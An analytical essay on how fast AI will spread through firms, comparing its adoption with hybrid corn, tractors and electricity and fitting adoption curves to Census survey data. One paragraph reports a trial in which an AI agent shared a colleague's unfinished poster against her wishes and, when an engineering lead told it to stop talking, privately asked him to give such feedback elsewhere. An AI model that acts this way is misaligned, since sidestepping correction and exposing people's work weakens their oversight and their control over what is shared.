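Southern farmers had to wait for hybrid corn bred for their climate. The closest equivalent for AI is the wait for better performance in the many languages where it is poor, but a single new model can shorten that wait in many countries.

Most of the remaining adaptation has to happen inside individual firms. In the business surveys Rinehart collected in 2026, managers consistently blamed slow adoption on poor or scattered data and on computer systems that don't work together. For example, a model can be good at accounting and still lack the information to identify which of a firm's three customer lists is correct.

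Suppliers do some of this work, as seed companies did. OpenAI sends engineers to help customers fit AI into their business. These engineers have worked with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers on pesticide advice for individual farms, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. An engineer's visit costs about the same whether the customer is large or small, so AI companies will probably serve large customers first, as seed salesmen went first to central Iowa.

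Firms also learn by hiring people who have used the technology elsewhere. *Worker Mobility and the Diffusion of Radical Technologies* (Hobler 2025) models this process and fits the model to data on American firms' use of predictive AI, the kind that makes forecasts. In the model, a technology spreads more slowly when few people have the necessary skills and those people can't easily change jobs. The model shows how scarce expertise could delay AI adoption, but it doesn't measure how much of the actual delay was due to scarce expertise.

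The finding therefore holds for firms but only partly for regions. A small San Francisco company with badly kept records may wait longer for useful AI than a well-organised bank in Nairobi.

### Durable old equipment slows replacement

Farmers who already owned horses often had good reason to keep using them, especially as the resale price fell. This finding doesn't hold for the start of AI adoption, because a chatbot runs on the computers a firm already owns, so the firm has little to scrap. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between AI adoption and capital spending, because companies buy AI as a service.

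Old technology may still slow adoption where AI would have to replace a core system. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are now plain. How often old software keeps firms from using AI more deeply is unknown.

Horse breeders cut the number of colts they raised long before most farmers had given up their horses. A firm can likewise reduce its staff without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. The companies in Anthropic's interviews described few layoffs but less hiring. Anthropic now gives a smaller share of its new jobs to junior technical staff, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

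This evidence comes from an AI company and its customers. Chen and Stratton studied a much larger group of firms and found no significant effect on employment after the firms adopted coding agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total employment. If AI replaces much work, hiring will probably fall before the total number of jobs does.

### Differing returns leave some rational non-users

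Some Kenyan farmers were right not to plant hybrid maize, because the extra harvest on their land would not have covered the cost. Few offices have that reason to avoid light use of a chatbot, which pays for itself if it saves a well-paid employee an hour a month. Redesigning a whole process around AI has a large fixed cost, so it may not pay for itself.

Suppose a redesign costs a firm $50,000 a year, including staff time, and saves $1,000 a year per employee. The redesign then saves money only in firms with more than 50 employees. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50, but they employ only about 27 percent of workers. AI could therefore transform the workplaces of most employees even if nearly all firms were right to refuse the redesign.

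AI use among British firms fits such a threshold. According to Coyle and colleagues, 24 percent of firms with fewer than ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with 44 percent of those with at least 250. But this doesn't prove that small firms were right not to use AI, since they may have worse managers or know less about it.

To find out how many non-users are making a sensible choice, researchers would have to estimate what those firms would have gained from AI, as Suri did for Kenyan farmers. Studies of AI have mostly measured the gains of firms that use it. Chatterji and colleagues cannot tell whether companies without ChatGPT Enterprise use another company's AI. Slok believes that companies outside the technology sector are pulling back because AI hasn't paid off. The share of American firms using AI was still rising in October 2026, but a firm that had cut back without stopping would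 still count as a user. Some non-users are very probably making a sensible choice, but their share is unknown.

### The argument that AI will spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity. They expect it to have profound effects that arrive gradually, over decades. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. AI affects the economy when people use it in their work, not when a company releases it.
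2. Large effects require people to learn new habits and organisations to change, and sometimes new laws as well.
3. People and institutions set the speed of those changes.
4. More capable AI does not remove most of these limits, because they lie outside the technology.
5. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades for the same reasons, so AI probably will too.

The evidence for the first step is good. Narayanan and Kapoor report that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reported that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. That share has since risen to 6.3 percent in one survey, which is still small.

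However, the thinking models are also a problem for the third and fourth steps. Their use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically determined when to use thinking. This change to the product removed the obstacle without users having to learn anything. Some limits that look like slow human habits are therefore faults in the technology.

Other limits are harder to remove this way. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often speeds up parts of the work that were not holding anyone back, because earlier technologies had already made them efficient. Lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit can use AI to write more. This makes more work for everyone and may not produce a better outcome, and better AI would not obviously help.

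If the fourth step is right, news about AI's abilities should barely affect a forecast of its spread. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, writing that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their argument. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

The last step depends on which earlier technologies are compared with AI. Electric motors support it well. Factory owners at first replaced the central steam engine with a motor and kept the belts and shafts that carried power to each machine. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025) recounts that the large gains came about thirty years later, when engineers designed factories with a small motor on every machine. But herbicide-tolerant soybeans took only eight years to go from 10 to 90 percent of their adoption ceiling, so earlier technologies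 did not all spread at the same speed.

Comparisons of the number of users give mixed results. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) finds that generative AI reached 39 to 45 percent of American adults in its fifth and sixth years, about the same as the share of households with internet access in the internet's fifth year. Home computers took 22 years to reach that level and household electricity took 26. But according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet around five. The two comparisons apparently count AI's years from different dates. Neither measures depth of use, which is the subject of the argument for slow adoption.

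Rinehart uses the tractor to make a similar case, arguing that AI is in its "Wheat Belt stage", useful for a few kinds of work, and will transform the economy only when firms have rebuilt their work around it. The comparison with the Wheat Belt is reasonable, although Iowa kept up with the wheat states until 1925. The claim about rebuilding fits the tractor less well, because the Corn Belt caught up within about a decade of getting a suitable machine, even though most buyers kept their horses for years afterwards. The tractor is therefore at least as useful to people who expect AI to spread quickly as to those who expect it to spread slowly.

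### The argument that AI will spread fast

Patel thinks people are making an excuse when they blame slow diffusion for AI's limited effect on most businesses. In his view, "these models just lack the capabilities necessary for broad economic value," above all the ability to learn on the job from experience and feedback, as a person does.

Patel argues that better AI would spread quickly because firms would find it easier to take on than people. Firms hire constantly, even though interviews reveal little about a candidate and a bad choice is expensive. An AI with human-like abilities could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and a firm that was happy with one copy could start another with exactly the same skills. Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who says advanced AI could join an economy immediately, as skilled and enterprising immigrants do. The Carnegie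 Endowment (2026) notes that some researchers call such systems "drop-in remote workers".

The comparison between AI and immigrant workers has limits. Foreign doctors and lawyers often have to requalify before they can practise. Immigrants also usually take existing jobs in organisations designed for people. AI could spread quickly into such jobs, but a firm would still have to reorganise to gain much from workers that can run around the clock and be copied.

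Fast diffusion of AI is also more likely because firms rent it over networks they already have, and it improves while they use it. ChatGPT Enterprise's text output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among customers who had joined by June 2025. Text is a poor measure of value, because a model can simply write longer answers. But growth accelerated for old and new customers at the same time in early 2026. If the acceleration had depended mainly on how long each company had been learning to use the product, it should have come later for newer customers, so a better product is a more likely explanation.

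Patel agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI has had less effect at work than its test scores would suggest. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, explains that the tasks easiest to turn into a test are the least like complex professional work. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Patel expects AI to spread very quickly once it becomes much more capable, but he thinks it may need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do. His forecast for the next few years is therefore almost as cautious as theirs, so we can't tell from slow adoption today which of them is right.

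*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the essay, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not show that AI belongs in the same class as past technologies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that AI might differ because an AI system could speed up its own integration, whereas a tractor could not help a farmer reorganise his farm.

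### Whether agents make reorganisation cheaper

Anthropic is a favourable place to test that possibility, since it builds the agents and its staff know them well. By August 2026 its agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers and colleagues found that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. But even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, so people were still doing much of the reorganising.

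Executives at other companies have told Ethan Mollick, a management professor, that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive in a year. In *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026), he writes that these teams also set off fights with other departments by starting to do their work. The figures are executives' impressions of their best teams, so they are weak evidence about the average firm. Chen and Stratton's average is far lower, but their data end in March 2026 and may miss gains from newer agents.

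Mollick also describes a trial in which Google researchers placed an AI agent on more than 20 real teams for five months, with its own account and the same access to files as a colleague. The agent did a lot of useful work, but it also bothered senior people with minor problems and posted a link to an unfinished poster whose owner had not wanted anyone to see it. When an engineering lead told it in a team channel to stop talking, it sent him a private message asking him to give such feedback elsewhere. A new employee might make the same mistakes, but would usually learn from them quickly.

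Agents therefore seem able to do much of the technical work of reorganisation, but not yet much of the work of reaching agreement and checking results. This could still speed up adoption considerably. Suppose a redesign takes twelve months, with eight spent on technical work and four on decisions and approvals. If agents do the technical work eight times as fast, the redesign takes five months. Further improvements in agents could save at most one more month unless people also decided faster or left more decisions to AI. On these figures, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that human decisions set a limit, but those decisions would add only months to a single project.

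### Whether liability and regulation stop firms

Banks worry about who pays if an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer does not want. Rob Hornby, who co-leads the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that companies that might be liable are "just stopping the activity". He advises companies on such problems, so he knows them well but also has a reason to stress them. Chen and Stratton note that companies usually put even coding tools through security and legal approval before a small trial, and that the time this takes differs greatly between firms.

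In medicine, liability restricts some uses of AI much more than others. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but their uses included simple tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage careless use. The survey is too old to show how doctors responded to more recent models.

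More reliable AI would weaken this obstacle but not remove it. If an agent makes a $5,000 mistake once in every 1,000 transactions, the expected cost is $5 per transaction. If it makes one in every 10,000, the cost falls to 50 cents, and many more uses become worthwhile. But a firm can only calculate this if it knows the error rate and how much a court could make it pay. Where the law forbids a use, a lower error rate helps only if it leads lawmakers to change the law, as European farmers found with genetically modified seed.

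Patel's comparison with hiring leaves out the question of who is responsible for mistakes. Employers have long experience with this question for employees, but much less for AI agents. Liability and regulation already limit some uses of AI in banking and medicine, which is a good reason to expect slower adoption there than in advertising or software.

### Whether new firms replace slow ones

Established firms don't all have to reorganise if new ones can take their customers. Much of the gain from electrifying factories came from newly designed plants, and some American farmland was first worked by tractor only after a neighbour who owned one bought it. *The Diffusion Dilemma* claimed in 2025 that nobody had yet built an organisation that made full use of AI. But start-ups built around AI now exist, and Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and Koning that found them to be smaller,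 less hierarchical and more reliant on engineers than comparable firms.

Large companies still appear to gain more from AI than small ones. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) describes a study by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues in which the gains from investing in AI were concentrated in larger firms. Large companies already have customers, data and money. They are also more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, although large buyers use it less per employee than smaller ones.

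New firms may still benefit from what large companies learn. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* cites research by Babina and Howell on how the returns to an established company's research can emerge in new firms. If three people can do the work of a department, they have a strong reason to leave and start a company, especially if other departments keep getting in their way.

Even a much better kind of firm needs time to take over an industry. Suppose firms built around AI have 1 percent of a market, and their sales grow 30 percent a year relative to everyone else's. They would reach half of the market in about seventeen and a half years, or in less than seven if their relative sales doubled every year. A software start-up can sometimes grow that fast because it needs few buildings or machines, but a new bank or hospital first needs a licence, a lot of money, and customers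 who trust it.

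## Putting numbers on AI adoption lags

A planner estimating when AI will be widely used can start from base rates, meaning how long comparable technologies took to spread. Hybrid corn took 4 to 12 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling in individual American states. Most of the 265 innovations that Arnulf Grubler, a scholar of technological change, collected took 15 to 30 years.

### What the base rates cover

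Technologies vary widely around those figures. In Grubler's data, colour television replaced black-and-white in the United States in 15 years, and cars replaced horses in France and Britain in 16. Radio took 25 years to spread through American homes, and railways took 47 years in France and 60 worldwide. Larger systems tend to take longer. In slides on the National Academies website, Grubler puts cheap, short-lived goods at under 10 years and infrastructure at more than 70.

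He also calls the idea that change is speeding up "more myth than reality", partly because many of the fast cases used infrastructure that already existed. Chatbots also use existing infrastructure, so the shorter adoption times are a fair comparison for light chatbot use, but a poor one for uses that require a firm to redesign its work.

For twelve innovations in four industries, Mansfield measured the time from the first firm's adoption until half the firms had adopted. It averaged 7.8 years and ranged from 0.9 to 15. If the first firm is one of 20, or 5 percent of the industry, the climb from 5 to 50 percent on a logistic curve takes about two-thirds as long as the climb from 10 to 90. On that assumption, Mansfield's average corresponds to a 10-90 time of nearly 12 years, and his range to about 1 to 22 years. He counted only larger firms, so his times are a better guide to AI adoption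 in large companies than in all businesses.

Fink and colleagues report that adoption lags between countries fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Part of that fall may arise because the newer technologies have not existed long enough to show long lags. Nobody in 2026 can observe a 40-year lag for a technology invented in 2005, so the average leaves out countries that have not yet adopted it.

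All these figures have a further bias, because researchers mostly study technologies that succeeded. Variable-rate fertilizer reached about half of the acres and then declined, but a forecaster who had applied hybrid corn's base rate to it in 2010 would have expected it to keep rising. Base rates therefore estimate how long adoption takes if a technology succeeds. If one in four technologies at AI's present stage stalls, a forecaster should give AI at most a 75 percent chance of reaching 90 percent of firms by any date, however distant.

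### A curve through the Census figures

The Census Bureau's survey of American businesses gives enough data for a worked example. In the survey period ending November 16, 2025, 17.3 percent of businesses answered yes to the question about AI in any business function. In the period ending October 4, 2026, 322 days (0.88 years) later, 24.6 percent did.

Suppose first that every business will eventually use AI, so the ceiling is 100 percent. The ratio of users to future users was 17.3/82.7, or 0.209, at the start, with a natural logarithm of −1.56. By October it was 24.6/75.4, or 0.326, with a logarithm of −1.12. The logarithm rose by 0.444 in 0.88 years, which gives a slope of 0.50 a year. Dividing 4.4 by the slope gives a 10-90 time of just under 9 years.

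If AI adoption levels off at 50 percent of businesses, the two ratios become 17.3/32.7 and 24.6/25.4. Their logarithms are −0.64 and −0.03, so the slope rises to 0.69. A ceiling of 30 percent gives a slope of 1.37.

| Ceiling (%) | Slope per year | 10-90 time (years) | Share in October 2027 (%) | Share in October 2029 (%) | Reaches 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 8.7 | 35 | 60 | Spring 2033 |
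| 50 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 33 | 44 | Early 2030 |
| 30 | 1.37 | 3.2 | 28 | 30 | Spring 2027 |

The 10-90 time is shortest in the scenario where the fewest firms use AI. The same two survey results could support a headline that adoption will be "nearly complete within a year" or one that it will take until 2033.

On the scale Griliches used, Iowa's switch to hybrid corn had a slope of 0.99, and the range of 4 to 12 years for single states corresponds to slopes from about 1.1 down to 0.37. The AI figures are national, so the closer comparison is the national curve for hybrid corn, which had a slope of about 0.6 up to 1946. A slope of 0.50 would mean that AI is spreading only a little more slowly than hybrid corn did nationally and almost four times as fast as the tractor, though it would put AI among the slower states. If the ceiling for AI adoption is 30 percent, its slope would be steeper than any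 state's.

If the endpoint is the latest result, 25.0 percent for the period ending November 1, 2026, the slope is 0.49 and the 10-90 time is 9 years. That survey used the "Super Intelligence" wording, which may have affected the result. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts the share of businesses that are unsure at 13.9 percent. That share has risen, but nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. If a quarter of the unsure businesses do use AI, the true adoption rate is about 3.5 points higher than the published rate.

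The older question, about using AI to produce goods or services, provides a rough check. Tabarrok noted that the share rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent two years later. That also gives a slope of about 0.5 if the ceiling is 100 percent. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the two series may well have different ceilings, because more firms can use AI somewhere in the business than in production.

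### Why the data cannot settle the ceiling

All three curves in the table pass through the same two points, so we can distinguish them only by the surveys in between. Halfway through the period, in late April 2026, the curve with a ceiling of 100 percent gives a share of 20.7 percent, and the one with a ceiling of 50 percent gives 20.9. That difference of 0.2 percentage points is too small to detect in this data, because the published share can move by more than a percentage point between surveys without any trend, as when it fell from 18.9 to 17.5 percent in early February.

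The data do count against the lowest ceiling, 30 percent. Under that ceiling, adoption would have grown fastest when the share reached 15 percent, before the series began. The share should then have risen by about 4 points in the first half of the period and 3 in the second. It actually rose by a little over 2 points and then by nearly 5. A ceiling near 30 percent would therefore require adoption to slow down very soon, after months of speeding up. It is also unlikely because about 40 percent of firms with at least 250 employees already use AI, and more than half of the businesses in the St. Louis Fed payment data were paying for it by September. But one would expect those firms to adopt first, and small firms could still level off much lower.

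Because adoption accelerated, the estimated slope depends on which months a forecaster uses. With the ceiling fixed at 100 percent, the surveys up to early May 2026 give a slope of 0.32 and a 10-90 time of 14 years, while those from early May to early October give 0.71 and 6 years. Fitting a line to all 24 surveys gives a slope of 0.50, but that figure looks more precise than it is, because eleven months of data leave the slope about as uncertain as the ceiling.

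### Counting workers or hours instead of firms

AI adoption reaches a given level much sooner in a forecast that counts workers whose employers use AI than in one that counts firms. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18 percent of firms used AI, but the share was 32 percent when firms were weighted by employment. If both shares rise toward 100 percent with a slope of 0.5, the weighted share passes 50 percent in mid-2027 and the unweighted share around the end of 2028. The gap could be wider, because large firms seem to be adopting AI faster. By Willison's calculation, the share of firms with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from about 30 to about 40 percent between February and October, a slope of roughly 0.7.

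Depth of use is much further behind. In May 2026, 45.2 percent of American workers used generative AI for their job, but they spent only about 14 percent of their working time with it, which came to 6.3 percent of all work hours. If the S-curve for users leveled off at 90 percent of workers, and they spent the same share of their time on AI, it would still account for less than 13 percent of hours.

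Forecasting hours of AI use directly requires a ceiling, and nobody has good evidence for one. If the ceiling is half of all work hours, AI use reaches a quarter of work hours in the spring of 2030 with a slope of 0.5, or in early 2034 with a slope of 0.25, which is close to that of satellite guidance on corn. Hours also become a worse measure as agents improve. An employee who spends two hours a day working through reports with a chatbot adds two hours to the total, but would add only ten minutes if an agent did the work and the employee just checked it for that long.

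### When a better model raises the ceiling

Fixing the ceiling also means assuming that the technology stays the same. Suppose AI use is heading for a ceiling of 50 percent of businesses, with the slope of 0.69 from the table. Growth would peak in late 2026 at nearly 9 points a year. By October 2028, 40 percent of businesses would be using AI and growth would have slowed to less than 6 points a year. To an analyst, the market would appear to be filling up. If a new model then made AI worthwhile for 80 percent of businesses, with the same slope, growth would jump to about 14 points a year, and use would pass 72 percent in early 2032. Similarly, later varieties of improved rice in India raised the ceiling to more than double the share of land the first varieties could have reached.

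Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, calls this error "low ceiling bias" and replaces the single curve with three stacked ones, for older machine learning, generative AI and agents, and autonomous AI. The curves describe how far one firm has changed, on a scale of 0 to 10. Their slopes are 0.38, 0.42 and 0.32 per month, or about 4 to 5 per year, compared with 0.99 per year for Iowa. At those slopes, each curve takes roughly one year to go from 10 to 90 percent. The curves start at different times, so the firm's total score takes almost four years to go from 1 to 9.

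Barr is right that one curve with a fixed ceiling will miss later waves. But each extra wave needs its own ceiling, slope and midpoint, and early data don't determine even one ceiling. Firms have barely begun to use the systems in the third wave, so its numbers are assumptions about the future. The smoothness of the combined curve is not evidence for them.

Use can also fall, then recover when a better version arrives. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) examines 18 months of data on a document analysis tool that a Fortune 500 company gave to 1,200 office workers. The tool began as a separate chat window, became part of the workers' usual software after six months, and could carry out tasks itself after a year. Weekly use dipped and then recovered. A plain logistic curve fitted the data poorly, with typical errors about four times those of a model that combined two processes. A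 forecaster who had extrapolated from the dip would have predicted failure, though this is only one tool in one company.

### How recent papers choose their curves

Few studies offer quantitative models of AI's diffusion, according to *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026). Researchers who need an adoption curve for another purpose often have to choose its parameters themselves, and these choices can determine the results.

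Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, estimate how far AI agents could take over 236 occupations in five American metropolitan areas by 2030. They multiply scores for what agents can do by a logistic curve projecting how widely firms will have deployed them. For the San Francisco Bay Area, they set the curve's slope at 0.85 and its ceiling at 92 percent. They compare the slope with three outside figures.

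| Basis | Slope per year | Implied 10-90 time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to job postings that mention AI, 2019–2026 | 0.13 | 34 |
| Fit to McKinsey's surveys of company AI use, 2017–2025 | 0.25 | 18 |
| Chosen for New York | 0.48 | 9 |
| Chosen for Seattle, Austin and Boston | 0.62 | 7 |
| Chosen for the San Francisco Bay Area | 0.85 | 5 |
| Derived from a Gartner projection for 2026 | 2.1 | 2 |

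Gupta and Kumar treat the McKinsey figure as a lower bound because it covers every kind of AI, and agents may spread faster. That is a reasonable argument for a slope above 0.25, but not for 0.85 in particular. The upper bound comes from the consultancy Gartner, which projected that the share of business applications containing AI agents would rise from less than 5 percent in 2025 to 40 percent by the end of 2026. This figure is also a forecast, and it counts applications that include an agent even if no customer uses it. The two bounds differ by a factor of eight, so almost any plausible slope would fall between them.

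The curve is also hard to reconcile with survey data. It puts deployment of agents at about 62 percent in the Bay Area and 34 percent in New York at the start of 2025, when fewer than 10 percent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used any AI in producing goods or services. The Bay Area is surely ahead of the country, and the survey counts small firms the same as large ones, but these differences would have to be enormous to explain the gap.

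Gupta and Kumar test how much the slope matters. With a slope of 0.85, 70.8 percent of occupations in the Bay Area pass their threshold for moderate risk by 2027. With 0.40 the figure is 2.5 percent, and with 1.20 it is 87.3 percent. Even the lowest slope they tried for the Bay Area is three times the one they fitted to job postings, although they describe the tested range as bracketing the fitted slope. The order of the cities stays the same in every scenario, but the dates depend almost entirely on the slope they chose.

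### Published forecasts

The forecasts with the best record look only a few months ahead. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and Allen (2026), in a note for the Federal Reserve, found that actual use at the end of June matched that share. Firms have since somewhat underestimated their use. In U.S. Census Bureau surveys from December 2025 to early May 2026, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and by the start of November 25 percent were using it. Such plans help estimate the current slope of adoption but provide almost no information about its ceiling.

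Longer forecasts mostly concern AI's economic effects. In July 2026, Aakash Kalyani, an economist at the St. Louis Fed, said that technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms. He told Lichtenberg (2026, *Fed study*) that cutting this lag to three to five years for AI "would be a huge change". He based this on historical precedent, and his colleague Serdar Ozkan cited the decades that factories needed to reorganise around electricity.

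Both economists were discussing when AI will raise productivity across the economy, which should happen later than the first use of a chatbot in most firms. As a forecast of the number of users, 20 to 30 years is too slow to fit the Census data unless growth drops sharply. Three to five years fits those data only if AI levels off at about 30 to 40 percent of businesses, or if adoption speeds up a good deal more. As a forecast of productivity, Kalyani's view has better support. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026. The study also used a language model to sort what executives said on calls with investors from 2000 through 2025. About 95 percent of their sentences linking AI to productivity were about future gains, compared with about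 three-quarters of their productivity sentences that did not mention AI.

Ozkan suggested that gains might also be slow to appear because AI can lower prices. When marketing material, for example, becomes cheap to produce, its price falls too, and the gain may never show up in the productivity figures. If he is right, a forecast could be correct about adoption but wrong about measured productivity.

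The largest recent survey of expert opinion, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, covered 560 people between October 2025 and February 2026. Most were members of the public (401), and the rest were leading economists (69), people who work in AI or on AI policy (52) and forecasters with a strong record (38). The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual economic growth of only 2.5 percent. Typical baseline forecasts from governments and private forecasters were 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

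Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that the experts they surveyed disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Some experts may expect small effects because they think AI will spread slowly, but they could also expect them because of bottlenecks or falling prices.

A growth forecast loosely limits how heavily its author can expect workers to use AI. Workers currently estimate that AI saves about a third of the time they spend using it. At that rate, half a percentage point of extra growth a year requires AI's share of work hours to rise by about 1.5 points a year, from 6.3 percent in 2026 to around 12 percent in 2030. The median forecast therefore doesn't require AI to transform most work by the end of the decade. If future AI saves much more time per hour of use, the forecast requires even less use.

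### Making a forecast

A forecaster can combine these pieces in five steps. The example here is the date by which half of American businesses will use AI.

1. Define use. At the end of 2025, three surveys put American AI adoption at 18, 41 and 78 percent, and Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, argues that all three were right about what they measured. With a slope of 0.5 and a ceiling of 100 percent, going from 18 to 78 percent takes five and a half years, so a vague definition can shift the forecast by that much. The example uses the Census measure, in which a business counts if it used AI in any function in the previous two weeks.

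2. Choose comparison cases by mechanism. Light use of a chatbot requires few other changes, so herbicide-tolerant soybeans, which took eight years, are a better comparison than the tractor, which took 33. For agents that take over a whole process, the tractor is the better choice. Where a law or a professional body has to approve the use, neither case helps much, and the forecast should be about that decision.

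3. State the ceiling and the reason for it. Most businesses with an office could find some use for a chatbot, which supports a ceiling well above 50 percent. Many small firms in construction, transport and retail may have little use for one, which is a reason to doubt 100.

4. Give a range. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the faster slope from the summer of 2026 brings the halfway mark in the spring of 2028, and the slower one from the preceding winter brings it in the spring of 2030. A ceiling of 70 percent, with the slope refitted to the whole period, gives the middle of 2029. With a ceiling of 50 percent or less, it never happens. A forecaster who gives that last case a probability of 20 percent should say so and spread only the other 80 percent over the dates.

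5. Name in advance what would change the forecast. If the Census share is still below 30 percent in October 2027, a low ceiling becomes much more likely, because the curves with ceilings of 50 and 100 percent are at 33 and 35 by then. Growth in construction and retail would be evidence for a high ceiling, and so would a low rate of firms giving up AI after trying it. Another change in the survey question would mean starting the calculation again.
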